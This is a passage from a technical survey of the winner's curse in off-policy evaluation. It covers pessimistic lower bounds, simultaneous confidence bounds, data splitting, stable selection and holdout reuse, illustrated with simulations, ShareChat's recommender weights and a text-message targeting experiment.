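Saito and Nomura simulated a site with ten actions and rewards of 0 or 1, so they could calculate every policy's true value. Each run had 1,000 logged rows for training and another 1,000 for validation. The software fitted a reward model to the training rows and used its predictions to build a policy that chose actions with higher predicted rewards more often. It then estimated the policy's value on the validation rows by importance sampling. The search started from the logging policy, ran 1,000 trials, and replaced its current choice whenever a new policy scored higher. They repeated this with 25 random seeds for each of three logging policies. The best achievable value was about 0.74.

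| Logging policy | Its true value | True value of the policy the search returned |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.50 | Much higher than the logging policy's |
| Moderately good | 0.58 | About the same |
| Nearly optimal | 0.72 | Clearly lower |

The validation estimate kept rising in all three settings and ended far above the true value. In the third, an analyst who could see only that estimate would have replaced a good policy with a worse one and reported a large improvement. The results were similar when Saito and Nomura used a doubly robust estimator or random search.

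### Why separate validation data did not help

The reward model never saw the validation rows, so the validation estimate is unbiased for any settings chosen beforehand. But the software consulted those rows 1,000 times to decide which policy to keep, which made them part of the fitting. Let $\theta^*$ be the settings with the highest true value, and $\hat\theta$ the settings with the highest estimate on the validation log $D$. Saito and Nomura's first proposition is

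$$\mathbb E\big[\hat V(\hat\theta;D)\big]\;\ge\;V(\theta^*)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[V(\hat\theta)\big].$$

The left inequality is the expected-maximum inequality again, and the right one holds because no choice can be better than the best one. A third log would give an estimate of the winner's value free of selection bias, but it would not improve the winner.

If each of the $n$ rows contributes between 0 and 1 to an estimate, then with probability $1-\delta$ the highest score among $K$ candidates exceeds the best true value by at most $\sqrt{\ln(K/\delta)/2n}$. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 rows and 95% confidence, this limit is 0.07. Importance weights can multiply a row's contribution by up to 10 under the uniformly random logging policy, which raises the limit to 0.70.

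The weights can be very large when the nearly optimal policy logged the data. That policy chose actions with probability proportional to $e^{20\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the action's expected reward, so it would take an action with an expected reward of 0.1 about nine million times less often than one with 0.9. In a log of 1,000 rows, a single rewarded row with a logged probability of 0.001 adds 1 to the estimate of any policy that is certain to take that action, even though no policy's true value can exceed 1.

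The overestimates therefore have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most are small but a few are huge. Write $\tau(\theta)=\hat V(\theta)-V(\theta)$ for the overestimate and $\hat\theta_{\max}$ for the settings with the highest validation score anywhere in the search space. The search may not have found these, so $\hat\theta$ now means the settings it returned. Saito and Nomura's second proposition splits the true loss into three parts:

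$$V(\theta^*)-V(\hat\theta)=\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\theta_{\max})-\hat V(\hat\theta)}_{\text{validation shortfall}}+\underbrace{\tau(\hat\theta)-\tau(\theta^*)}_{\text{extra overestimation}}-\underbrace{\big(\hat V(\hat\theta_{\max})-\hat V(\theta^*)\big)}_{\text{fixed by the log}} .$$

Suppose the best settings are worth 0.70 and score 0.68. The search returns settings that score 0.88 but are worth only 0.60, and the highest score available was 0.90. The three parts of the loss add up to 0.02 + 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.10. A more thorough search could remove the 0.02 shortfall in score, but the settings that score 0.90 might be worth even less than 0.60.

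A search that finds higher validation scores can therefore produce a worse policy. The software used a tree-structured Parzen estimator, an adaptive method that concentrates new trials near settings that have already scored well. If those settings scored well because of a few lucky rows, similar settings probably benefit from the same rows. Random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose new trials. With the moderately good logging policy, Saito and Nomura found that the adaptive search sampled badly overestimated settings more often than random search did. With the nearly optimal logging policy, the adaptive search reached higher validation scores than random search but a lower true value.

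Splitting the data at the wrong step can also make the bias worse. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* examined policies that an algorithm learned from the same data used to score them. Refitting only the outcome model on separate parts of the data increased the doubly robust estimator's bias by 16% to 36% in eight settings with known effects. The algorithm had selected people whose outcomes were high by chance. A model fitted to those outcomes fits much of the chance excess, while a model fitted on other parts of the data leaves it in the errors, which the doubly robust correction adds back to the estimate. Relearning the policy on separate parts reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, but the estimate then applies to the learning procedure, not to one particular policy.

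### Ranking by a lower bound

Instead of ranking candidates by their estimates, an analyst can rank them by their lower confidence bounds. Researchers call this pessimism. Saito and Nomura use a bound based on Student's t-distribution,

$$\hat V_-(\pi)=\hat V(\pi)-t_{1-\delta}\times\text{standard error},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error.

Suppose a site has 1,000 logged visits and wants to choose between always showing a long feature and always showing a news story. The logging policy showed the feature 2% of the time and the news story 50% of the time.

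| | Always the feature | Always the news story |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rows | 20 | 500 |
| Clicks in those rows | 3 | 60 |
| Importance weight | 50 | 2 |
| Estimated clicks per visit | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| Standard error | 0.087 | 0.015 |
| 95% lower bound | 0.008 | 0.095 |

The feature has the higher estimate, but the news story has the higher lower bound. One fewer click would have cut the feature's estimate to 0.10, below the news story's.

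Ranking policies by this lower bound prevents a single lucky row from putting a policy first. If one row supplies a policy's entire estimate, the standard error is about as large as the estimate, so subtracting 1.6 standard errors gives a negative number.

This protection depends on rewards never being negative. In the eight-row log, when the absence of a click was scored as −1, a policy that reversed every logged choice got a perfect score of zero because it matched no rows. Every weighted reward was zero, so the standard error was zero and the lower bound was also perfect. An analyst whose reward includes penalties should add a constant that makes every reward non-negative before ranking policies by their lower bounds.

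Pessimism limits the damage from badly logged candidates. Let $L(\pi)$ be a policy's lower bound, $\tilde\pi$ the policy with the highest bound, and $\pi^*$ the truly best policy. If the bounds hold, then

$$V(\tilde\pi)\ge L(\tilde\pi)\ge L(\pi^*),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V(\pi^*)-V(\tilde\pi)\le V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*).$$

As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, the loss depends only on how far the method underestimates the best policy's value. If the news story is truly best, with a value of 0.12, the site loses at most 0.025 clicks per visit. If the feature is best, with a value of 0.15, the site could lose up to 0.142, so the guarantee is almost useless. Ranking by the estimates has no such guarantee, because the loss also depends on the error in the estimate for whichever policy ranks first. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026)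 proves a similar result for some goals other than the average reward, using bounds on the whole distribution of rewards.

### What the remedy achieved

Saito and Nomura combined the lower bound with an imitation penalty, which mixes each learned policy $\hat\pi$ with the logging policy:

$$\pi_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\pi+\alpha\,\pi_0 .$$

Mixing changes an importance weight $w$ to $(1-\alpha)w+\alpha$, so with an even mix a weight of 50 becomes 25.5. The software starts with an even mix and adjusts $\alpha$ as it searches. After each trial, it uses a t-test to compare the new policy with the logging policy. It moves $\alpha$ towards 1 if the logging policy keeps doing better and towards 0 if it keeps doing worse.

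With the nearly optimal logging policy, the new method avoided the large loss that the ordinary search caused. With the moderately good one, both methods were slightly better than the logging policy on average, but the new method was much more consistent across seeds. With random logging, the new method also found good policies, though more slowly, because it began by imitating a poor one.

Most of the benefit came from the imitation penalty. With the nearly optimal logging policy, the lower bound improved the final true value by 1.6% and the imitation penalty improved it by 23.6%. On real data from a fashion retailer, the combined method with importance sampling raised the estimated click rate from 0.520% to 0.521%. This result is averaged over only five runs, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

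The t-based bound assumes that the average weighted reward is roughly normal, which is doubtful when a few rows have huge weights. In Saito and Nomura's simulations, it still failed only about 5% of the time, the rate they had allowed. The Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds, which don't need this assumption, never failed but were much looser.

### A valid bound is not yet valid for the winner

As with Komorowski's 500 models, picking the highest of many lower bounds favours those that are too high. If 1,000 policies are equally good, with equal standard errors and independent errors, the highest 95% lower bound is almost certain to be above its policy's true value.

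Saito and Nomura's bound doesn't account for the number of trials, so it can help to rank policies but doesn't guarantee the value of the policy it selects. Dividing the allowed chance of error by the number of candidates would correct this for a list fixed beforehand, but not for an adaptive search like the one for ventilator rewards.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a bound for self-normalised estimates and showed how to correct it for selection. For one fixed policy, with probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$,

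$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\Big(B\,\big(\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)-\varepsilon\big)_+-\sqrt{\tfrac{x}{2n}}\Big)_+ ,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The margin $\varepsilon$ is larger when redrawing the action in a single row could change the estimate a lot. The factor $B$ is at most 1 and corrects for the bias of self-normalisation. The last term allows for chance in which visitors appeared in the log.

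Kuzborskij and colleagues replace $x$ with $x+\ln N$ so that the bound holds for the best of $N$ candidates. At 95% confidence, $x$ is 3.7, and allowing for 1,000 candidates raises it to 10.6, which makes the margins roughly two-thirds wider.

Neither $\varepsilon$ nor $B$ depends on the rewards, so an analyst can calculate them once per policy, by simulating new actions from the logging policy, and reuse them for later rewards. But the proof requires that exactly one action in each context earns 1 and all others earn 0. That holds for classification, where each item has one correct label, but not for clicks, since a reader might click on any of several articles, or for a reward that subtracts points for complaints.

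They tested the bound on eight classification datasets with three candidates each, one of which strongly favoured the correct action. Choosing by the bound gave an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91 on every dataset, while choosing by the doubly robust estimate gave between 0.21 and 0.91. On two datasets, every bound they compared was too loose to use at 99% confidence, so they lowered the level to 95% for those two. This is reasonable in a methods paper, but an analyst who did it in a real evaluation would be making another choice after seeing the data.

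### Tighter bounds and better choices

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, found a much tighter bound. For non-negative rewards, their estimator is

$$\hat V_\lambda(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1\lambda\ln(1+\lambda w_i r_i).$$

The logarithm barely changes small weighted rewards but shrinks large ones. The example of the feature and the news story shows this with $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$. A click on the feature counts 30 times instead of 50, while a click on the news story counts 1.94 times instead of 2. The feature's estimate falls to 0.090 and the news story's only to 0.116. The rest of the bound is the same for every policy, so the analyst can choose the policy with the highest smoothed estimate.

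On one dataset with 16,384 rows, this method guaranteed 96% of the policy's true value, compared with 74% for the bound by Kuzborskij and colleagues. With 256 rows, the new bound guaranteed 64% and the older one guaranteed nothing. Sakhi and colleagues ran 110 selection tests in which the logging policy was one of four candidates. Ordinary estimates sometimes led to a policy worse than the logging policy, but the pessimistic methods never did. The smoothed estimate found the best policy about as often as the self-normalised estimate. Including the logging policy among the candidates matters because its weights are all 1, so a pessimistic method can fall back on it.

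The constant $\lambda$ is another setting that an analyst could tune after seeing the results. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, avoid it with a bound based on betting. To test whether a policy's value could be as low as $\nu$, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction $b$ of it on each logged row. A weighted reward of $Y$ multiplies the gambler's money by

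$$1-b+b\,\frac{Y}{\nu}.$$

If the true value is $\nu$, this factor averages 1, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The analyst rules out every $\nu$ at which the gambler would have ended with more than 20 units, and the smallest remaining value is the 95% lower bound. The method averages over all possible stakes, so it needs no tuning.

Ryu and colleagues used the betting bound to choose among 48 policies, produced by six learning methods with eight settings each. They tested it on three datasets at three sample sizes, with 50 seeds. In all nine cases, its choice was the best or statistically tied with the best. On the smallest sample of one dataset, it improved on a policy learned by plain importance sampling by 44%, compared with 35% for logarithmic smoothing. The differences were usually smaller, and on one full dataset logarithmic smoothing did slightly better.

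Training objectives can also include pessimism, but the evidence for this is less favourable. In experiments with large numbers of actions, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) found that four pessimistic objectives, including one based on logarithmic smoothing, did not beat a simpler objective at any penalty strength.

### When the best policy is poorly logged

Importance sampling can also overlook a good policy. Suppose a candidate policy always shows an article that the logging policy shows on 1% of visits, and the log has 50 rows. There is a 61% chance that the article never appears in the log, in which case the candidate's estimated value is zero however good it is. If the article appears once and gets a click, the estimate is two clicks per visit. A candidate like this will usually lose to a single better-logged one, but among a thousand poorly logged candidates,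 one of the rare overestimates will probably win. Choosing by a lower bound corrects for these overestimates but makes it more likely that a good, poorly logged policy is overlooked.

The benchmark in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* provides evidence of the first problem. Importance sampling picked the candidate that was easiest to evaluate up to 2.8 times as often as that candidate was truly best. With about seven candidates evaluated on the same log, importance sampling picked the best one in about 32% of cases and a model-based estimator did so in about 34%, compared with 15% for a random choice.

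Choosing among policies that make sequences of decisions can be far harder. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the worst case, finding the better of two policies takes no less data than estimating their values. Their proof uses a selection method to estimate a policy's value. They add a first step at which one candidate collects a known reward and the other follows the policy. If the method selects the policy, its value is probably above the known reward, so they raise that reward and run the selection again. Repeating this narrows down the value, so a selection method that needed little data would also give an evaluation method that needed little data.

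Without further assumptions, the number of logged sequences needed grows in proportion to $A^{H-1}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. The sepsis studies have 25 actions and 18 steps, which gives about $6\times10^{23}$ sequences. Real problems are usually easier than the worst case, but practical methods can still rank policies badly. Liu and colleagues trained 90 policies on Atari games and scored them with fitted Q evaluation, the method that ranked policies best in Tang and Wiens's simulated sepsis task. The scores were only weakly related to the policies' true performance.

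*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* assumes that the chosen policy will need a separate test, and optimises the $z$-score expected in that test. The algorithm uses the training data and the contexts in the test log, but not the test outcomes, so the test stays valid.

### Choosing ranking weights by whether users return

The social media company ShareChat used a lower bound to choose among possible rewards. In the study by its researchers, *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, a model predicts nine kinds of behaviour for each video, such as whether the user will like it, share it or end the session. The site ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predictions,

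$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k a_k f_k(u,i),$$

where $f_k(u,i)$ is the predicted behaviour of user $u$ towards video $i$. The problem is to choose the weights $a_k$.

The researchers treated the whole set of weights as one action and judged it by whether users kept coming back, an outcome outside the formula. They randomised the weights for 4.5 million users and recorded three weeks of behaviour. This gave them an ordinary log of actions, probabilities and outcomes, from which they could estimate how other weights would have performed.

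No user is likely to have received exactly the weights that a candidate policy would use, so requiring an exact match would leave no data. The researchers instead estimated the value of drawing weights from a normal distribution centred on the candidate, and planned to deploy the candidate itself. A wider distribution uses more of the log, but the estimate is less specific to the candidate. They also advise against drawing the logged weights uniformly from a fixed range. With eight weights, only 17% of uniform draws would have every weight in the middle 80% of its range, so the log would contain little data near the current settings, where most realistic changes lie.

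The policy they selected had the highest lower bound. Standard confidence intervals were too narrow when a few users carried most of the weight, so the researchers replaced the sample size $N$ with

$$\tilde N=1+N\,\frac{\text{ESS}-1}{\text{ESS}},$$

where ESS is the effective sample size. This multiplies the width of the interval by about $\text{ESS}/(\text{ESS}-1)$. An effective sample size of 2 doubles the width, while one of 100 adds only 1%.

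Their preferred version of the effective sample size accounts for the reward by dividing the sum of all the weighted rewards, ignoring their signs, by the largest one. In the earlier example, this gives 3 for the feature and 60 for the news story, the number of clicks each received. The correction widens the feature's interval by half and the news story's by about 2%. In simulations, intervals with this correction reached the intended 95% coverage with as little as one-sixtieth of the data on average.

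Even with 4.5 million users, retention was too noisy to use directly. The interval for the selected weights included improvements of up to 300%, which no change in ranking could plausibly produce. The researchers therefore used a "learnt reward", a combination of user signals trained on past A/B tests to detect improvements in the company's long-term goals. Under this reward, the estimated gain was statistically significant at some widths of the normal distribution but not others, so choosing the width after seeing the results could have made the gain look stronger than it was.

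The online tests didn't have this problem, because the weights were fixed before the tests began. The researchers compared the new weights with the existing ones for two weeks on two short-video platforms, each with more than 160 million monthly users. Platform A used one set of weights everywhere, and platform B used different weights for different feeds. The table gives 95% intervals for the relative change, corrected for testing several outcomes.

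| Outcome | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Retention (returned the next day) | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The learnt reward rose on both platforms, so the offline method did improve what it was optimising. Retention clearly rose only on platform B. On platform A, the interval rules out a gain of more than 0.07%, and retention may have fallen slightly. Next-day return is a short-term measure, and two weeks is too short to show whether users stayed for months.

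## Text messages, two outcomes and 2,949 policies: splitting, simultaneous bounds and stable selection compared

ShareChat's researchers merged several user signals into one learnt reward before choosing their ranking weights. Companies often keep outcomes separate instead, trying to improve one while limiting how far the others may worsen. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) used a log of this kind from a large technology company's text-message experiment. Messages can bring users back, but each one costs money, so the company wanted to target the users most likely to respond. The study applied several corrections for the winner's curse to the same data, which makes their drawbacks easy to compare.

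Each user received one of two treatments at random with equal probability, and the company recorded retention and the cost of delivering messages. The log has about 1.2 million rows. Building the candidate policies used most of them, leaving about 13,000 for choosing a policy and testing it. The 2,949 candidates are threshold rules based on predicted treatment effects, and they approximate the best available trade-offs between retention and cost.

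### What counts as a mistake

The existing rule, $\pi_0$, gives everyone the same treatment. A new policy must raise retention, and it may increase cost by at most 50%. These conditions give two margins, and both have to be positive:

$$D_{\text{ret}}(\pi)=V_{\text{ret}}(\pi)-V_{\text{ret}}(\pi_0),\qquad D_{\text{cost}}(\pi)=1.5\,V_{\text{cost}}(\pi_0)-V_{\text{cost}}(\pi).$$

The company wants the policy with the highest retention among those that meet both conditions. Cho and colleagues allowed each method a 10% chance of recommending a policy that fails either condition. If no policy has strong enough evidence, the method keeps the existing rule. A method could be perfectly safe by never recommending a change, so they also measured how often each method recommends one (the detection rate) and the average gain in retention.

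The effects are tiny compared with the noise. With the 13,000 rows, some margins are only 0.008 standard errors. Even a single test with a 10% error rate would need about 330 million rows to have a 50% chance of detecting a margin that small.

Ignoring the search over policies can lead to a harmful choice in such data. Cho, Pop and colleagues (*CSPI-MT*, 2024) simulated a treatment that slightly harmed everyone, so no policy could beat treating nobody. Picking the policy with the highest estimated gain led to one worse than treating nobody more than 80% of the time.

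As with Komorowski's 500 sepsis models, choosing by confidence bounds doesn't remove selection bias unless the bounds are adjusted for the number of candidates. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026) picks a policy using a 95% lower bound on a main outcome and a 95% upper bound on harm, and states that it doesn't make this adjustment.

### Splitting the log

The simplest correction is to split the rows at random into two parts. On the first part, the analyst computes lower bounds for both margins of every policy and picks the policy with the highest estimated retention among those whose bounds are both positive. If there are none, the analyst picks the policy whose worse bound is highest. The analyst then tests only that policy on the second part.

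The test rows were not used to make the choice, so the number of candidates no longer matters. Dividing the 10% error rate equally between the two margins leaves 5% for each, so each estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. Half the log gives standard errors $\sqrt2$ times as large, so this threshold equals 2.33 standard errors of the full log.

An analyst who needs only a yes or no can use a less strict test. A bad policy fails at least one condition, so it can pass only if the test of that condition is wrong. Each test can therefore use the full 10% error rate, which lowers the requirement from 1.645 to 1.28 standard errors. The analyst needs to divide the error rate only when also reporting bounds on retention and cost that must hold simultaneously.

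Splitting tests only one policy, chosen from noisy estimates. In the 2024 study, Cho and colleagues instead used 20% of the rows to choose several policies to test. Their method starts with the policy most likely to pass, then adds policies with larger estimated gains as long as the projected lower bounds for the whole list stay above zero. At a 5% error rate, it passed the test more than twice as often as an older splitting method in two simulations, and 50% more often on data from a French job-counselling experiment. A version that tested only one policy improved results by a similar amount, so much of the benefit probably came from using a doubly robust estimator instead of importance sampling.

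If several policies pass, the analyst can pick the one with the highest estimate on the whole log. This is safe because all of them have passed, but the chosen policy's estimate is again too high on average.

### Bonferroni and the empirical Bernstein bound

The Bonferroni correction uses every row for both choosing and testing, and makes each test stricter. With 2,949 policies and two outcomes, there are 5,898 margins. If each bound has a 0.1/5,898 chance of failing, or about 1 in 59,000, the chance that any of them fails is at most 10%, however the errors are correlated. The bounds hold simultaneously with at least 90% probability, so the analyst can pick any policy for any reason. If the errors are normal, an estimate has to be 4.15 standard errors above zero to pass.

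The normal approximation is least reliable this far into the tail. For a guarantee at any sample size, Cho and colleagues use importance sampling with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which the ventilator study used in a slightly different form. The lower bound for margin $j$ is

$$L_j(\pi)=\hat D_j(\pi)-\hat\sigma_j(\pi)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\frac{3MS}{2\alpha}}{n}}-\frac{3R_j\ln\frac{3MS}{2\alpha}}{n}.$$

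Here $M$ is the number of policies, $S$ the number of outcomes, $\alpha$ the error rate and $\hat\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of the rows' contributions to the estimate. (The printed formula has $\delta$ where it needs $\alpha$.) $R_j$ bounds the range of those contributions. For the retention margin, $R_j$ is 4 with an outcome between 0 and 1 and a fair coin.

The logarithm is 11.4, so the first deduction is 4.77 standard errors. Suppose a policy changes the treatment of half the users, and half of all users stay. With 13,000 rows, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points and the second deduction is another 1.1 points, so the policy would need an estimated gain of 5.2 points to offset both deductions. With 1,000 rows it would need 29 points, which no change in text messages is likely to produce.

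The second deduction, which the ventilator study left out, is manageable here because the coin toss limits importance weights to 2. But guarantees that hold at every sample size can still be too strict to be useful. In the 2024 study, one based on Hoeffding's inequality never detected an improvement, although at least half of the candidates beat the existing rule.

### Simulating the errors together

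Bonferroni makes no use of the correlation between errors, which is high for rules with nearby thresholds. The sup-t bound takes it into account as follows:

1. Estimate every margin and its standard error, and use the same rows to estimate how the errors vary together.
2. Simulate a full set of errors from a normal distribution with those covariances. The 2024 study did this 10,000 times.
3. Divide each simulated error by its standard error and record the largest result in each set.
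4. Find the number $q$ that 90% of these maxima stay below.
5. Subtract $q$ standard errors from every estimate.

If all 5,898 errors were independent, $q$ would be 4.13, almost the same as with Bonferroni. If every pair had a correlation of 0.9, $q$ would be about 2.4. That is only slightly stricter than the 2.33 required by a half split, and the analyst could use all the rows to choose. However, the simultaneous bounds rely on the normal approximation for thousands of margins at once.

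Cho and colleagues use sup-t bounds in their method, but only for a shortlist of policies. They don't list a sup-t bound over all 2,949 policies among the methods they compare, though it might have been the strongest competitor because threshold policies overlap so much.

### Adding noise to the choice

Stable selection limits the winner's curse by adding random noise to the choice, so that no single row has much influence on it. A selection method is $\varepsilon$-stable if replacing any one row changes the probability of any selection by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The idea comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics that reveal little about any individual.

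Zrnic and Jordan (2020), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, apply stable selection to picking the highest of many estimates. They add noise to each estimate, pick the highest noisy score, and build a confidence interval around the winner's original estimate. With 500 independent estimates and one choice of settings, the 95% interval extends 2.6 standard errors each way, compared with 3.9 under Bonferroni. But this narrower interval requires noise that is typically about 8 standard errors, so the method reliably finds the best option only if that option is far ahead of the others.

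In simulations of choosing a variable for a regression, Zrnic and Jordan found that stable selection chose better than splitting when both gave intervals of about the same width. Stable selection also works when rows depend on each other, as in a time series, where a random split may not give two independent parts. Other methods need no added noise and correct the winner's estimate by conditioning on its having won.

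In the text-message study, Cho and colleagues use noise to shortlist policies. Each policy's score is the smaller of its two confidence bounds. The algorithm goes through the policies in order, adds noise to each score, and shortlists the policy if the result exceeds a threshold of zero plus its own noise, stopping at ten policies. It then computes sup-t bounds for the shortlist from all the rows, without noise, and recommends the policy with the highest estimated retention among those with two positive bounds.

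To allow for the selection, the algorithm computes the final bounds at a stricter error rate,

$$\alpha'=(\alpha-\delta)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2}-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is any number between 0 and $\alpha$, fixed beforehand. The study sets $\varepsilon\sqrt n=0.1$. With $\delta=0.01$, the stricter rate is $0.09\times e^{-0.168}$, or about 0.076, and the best choice of $\delta$ raises it to 0.081. Bounds computed at a 7.6% error rate therefore still hold at 10% after the selection. Ten policies have 20 margins, so even without help from correlation, each one needs at most 2.67 standard errors.

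The table compares the methods using the normal approximation, in standard errors of the full log. The last column gives the chance that a policy with a true margin of 3 standard errors passes that test, if the method selects it.

| Method | Rows used for choosing | Margins tested | Standard errors required | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% for choosing | 25% | 2 | 1.90 | 83% |
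| Split, 50% for choosing | 50% | 2 | 2.33 | 68% |
| Split, 75% for choosing | 75% | 2 | 3.29 | 44% |
| Bonferroni | All | 5,898 | 4.15 | 13% |
| Sup-t on every policy, correlation 0.9 | All | 5,898 | 2.4 | 73% |
| Stable selection of ten policies | All, with noise | 20 | 2.67 | 63% |

The noise in stable selection makes its choice of policies very poor, even though the method looks good in this table. The study's outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so no retention margin can exceed 1. With 13,000 rows and the published formulas and settings, the noise added to each score is typically about 28 in the finite-sample version and 240 in the version based on the normal approximation. Even with the smaller noise, raising a policy's score by 1, the difference between keeping no users and keeping all of them, would increase its chance of making the shortlist only from about 50% to 51%. The noise shrinks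 as the log grows, but reducing it to one percentage point would take about 100 billion rows.

So the shortlist is close to ten policies picked blindly. The algorithm usually fills it from the first few dozen policies, and the order of the list matters more than the data. An analyst could instead pick ten policies by their results on the 1.2 million rows that built them, then test those ten on the 13,000 rows. This would need a margin of 2.58 standard errors, with no further correction for selection.

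### What each method found

To test the methods on less data, Cho and colleagues ran 300 simulations with samples of different sizes drawn from the 13,000 rows. They judged the recommendations against values estimated from the data. They report that stable selection raised detection rates by up to 300% and average gains by up to 150%, while keeping its error rate within the allowed 10%. Both increases are the largest they found, so they overstate the typical benefit. With the normal approximation, stable selection helped most at about 1,000 rows.

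Choosing the shortlist almost at random may explain this success. With 1,000 rows, some margins are only 0.002 standard errors, so a split uses much of its data on a choice that is mostly luck. Bonferroni uses no data for choosing but requires very strong evidence for each policy. The candidates had already come from a much larger set of rows, so ten arbitrary ones had a good chance of including an acceptable policy, and testing ten is far easier than testing 2,949.

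The methods ranked differently on simulated data with clearer effects, where the smallest margin was 0.137 standard errors at 1,000 rows. Each cell shows the detection rate, then the average gain in the main outcome.

| Method | 500 policies | 1,000 policies | 2,500 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% for choosing | 47%, 0.046 | 51%, 0.049 | 51%, 0.051 |
| Split, 50% for choosing | 40%, 0.038 | 38%, 0.037 | 40%, 0.040 |
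| Split, 75% for choosing | 21%, 0.017 | 22%, 0.021 | 21%, 0.018 |
| Bonferroni | 63%, 0.050 | 54%, 0.043 | 54%, 0.036 |
| Stable selection | 19%, 0.021 | 23%, 0.026 | 20%, 0.024 |

No method recommended a policy that broke the conditions. Bonferroni detected improvements most often, and multiplying the number of policies by five lowered its detection rate by only nine percentage points. Its average gain fell more, probably because a very strict test favours policies that differ little from the existing rule and so have small standard errors. With 1,000 or more policies, using 25% of the rows for selection gave the highest average gain. Stable selection recommended a change in about 20% of runs however many policies there were, as expected if the data hardly affect its shortlist.

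An analyst with a noisy log and good earlier data should therefore use the earlier data to choose a few policies to test. Without earlier data, splitting the log and reserving most rows for testing is a reasonable default. If the candidate policies are few or similar, simultaneous bounds over the whole list make splitting unnecessary.

### A third outcome, added after looking

Suppose the company later notices that its log also records opt-outs, and that its chosen policy seems to reduce them. The bounds on retention and cost still hold, but they don't cover the claim about opt-outs, since the company may have noticed that outcome only because it looked good.

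Including the outcome beforehand would have made the tests only slightly stricter. A third outcome raises the number of margins to 8,847 and the Bonferroni requirement from 4.15 to 4.24 standard errors. Even 20 outcomes would raise it only to about 4.65. After a split, testing three margins instead of two raises the requirement from 1.645 to 1.83 standard errors of the test half. So it makes sense to list every outcome that might matter before examining the results.

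Evaluating an outcome that wasn't on the list normally requires a fresh log. The company can reuse the existing log if it has reserved part of the error rate, say 2 of the 10 percentage points, and someone who hasn't seen any results names the new outcome. A reward that adds points for retention and subtracts points for cost needs no reserve, because the two existing bounds give a bound for every such weighting. An unlimited choice of other rewards requires different guarantees.

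If opt-outs look bad, simultaneous bounds on all 2,949 policies allow the company to switch to any other policy whose retention and cost bounds are positive. After a split, only the tested policy has valid bounds, and testing a replacement means reusing the test rows.

### Using the same held-out log repeatedly

A held-out log stops protecting against selection bias when its results influence what the analyst tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training rows and 10,000 held-out rows, each with 10,000 random variables and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. The simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on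 the held-out rows was over 63%.

Each variable that passed the check had a slight chance correlation with the held-out labels, about 0.015 on average. One correlation that small is harmless, but the classifier added up 500 of them. The same thing can happen to a company that tests a targeting rule on held-out data, adjusts the rule based on the results and tests it again.

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, which controls what the analyst learns from the held-out rows. For each question, it compares the answers from the training rows and the held-out rows. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the held-out answer with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more answers. In the experiment with random labels, it prevented the false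 63%.

The analyst can ask a huge number of questions this way, provided few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) objects that an analyst who explores freely will propose many bad hypotheses and soon exhaust the budget for such questions. The published theorem also requires about 65 million held-out rows to answer 1,000 questions to within 5 percentage points, with a budget of ten and a 10% chance of error. The experiment used less cautious settings than the proof needs.

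Revealing only whether each policy passed gives simpler protection. Suppose a company tests up to ten policies on the same rows, one after another, and stops at the first that passes. It runs each new test only if all the earlier ones failed, so its way of choosing policies can lead to at most ten. Dividing the error rate among their 20 margins is enough, which sets the requirement at 2.58 standard errors. If the company continues after a pass, its next choice can depend on the whole sequence of passes and failures. Ten tests could then involve any of 1,023 policies, and the requirement rises to 3.90 standard errors.

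*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies this counting argument to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that pass a benchmark. Its method, REUSE, reveals only the decisions and divides the allowed error among all possible decision sequences. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), live experiments with existing evaluation frameworks had up to 20.7% false promotions, and REUSE reduced this to zero.

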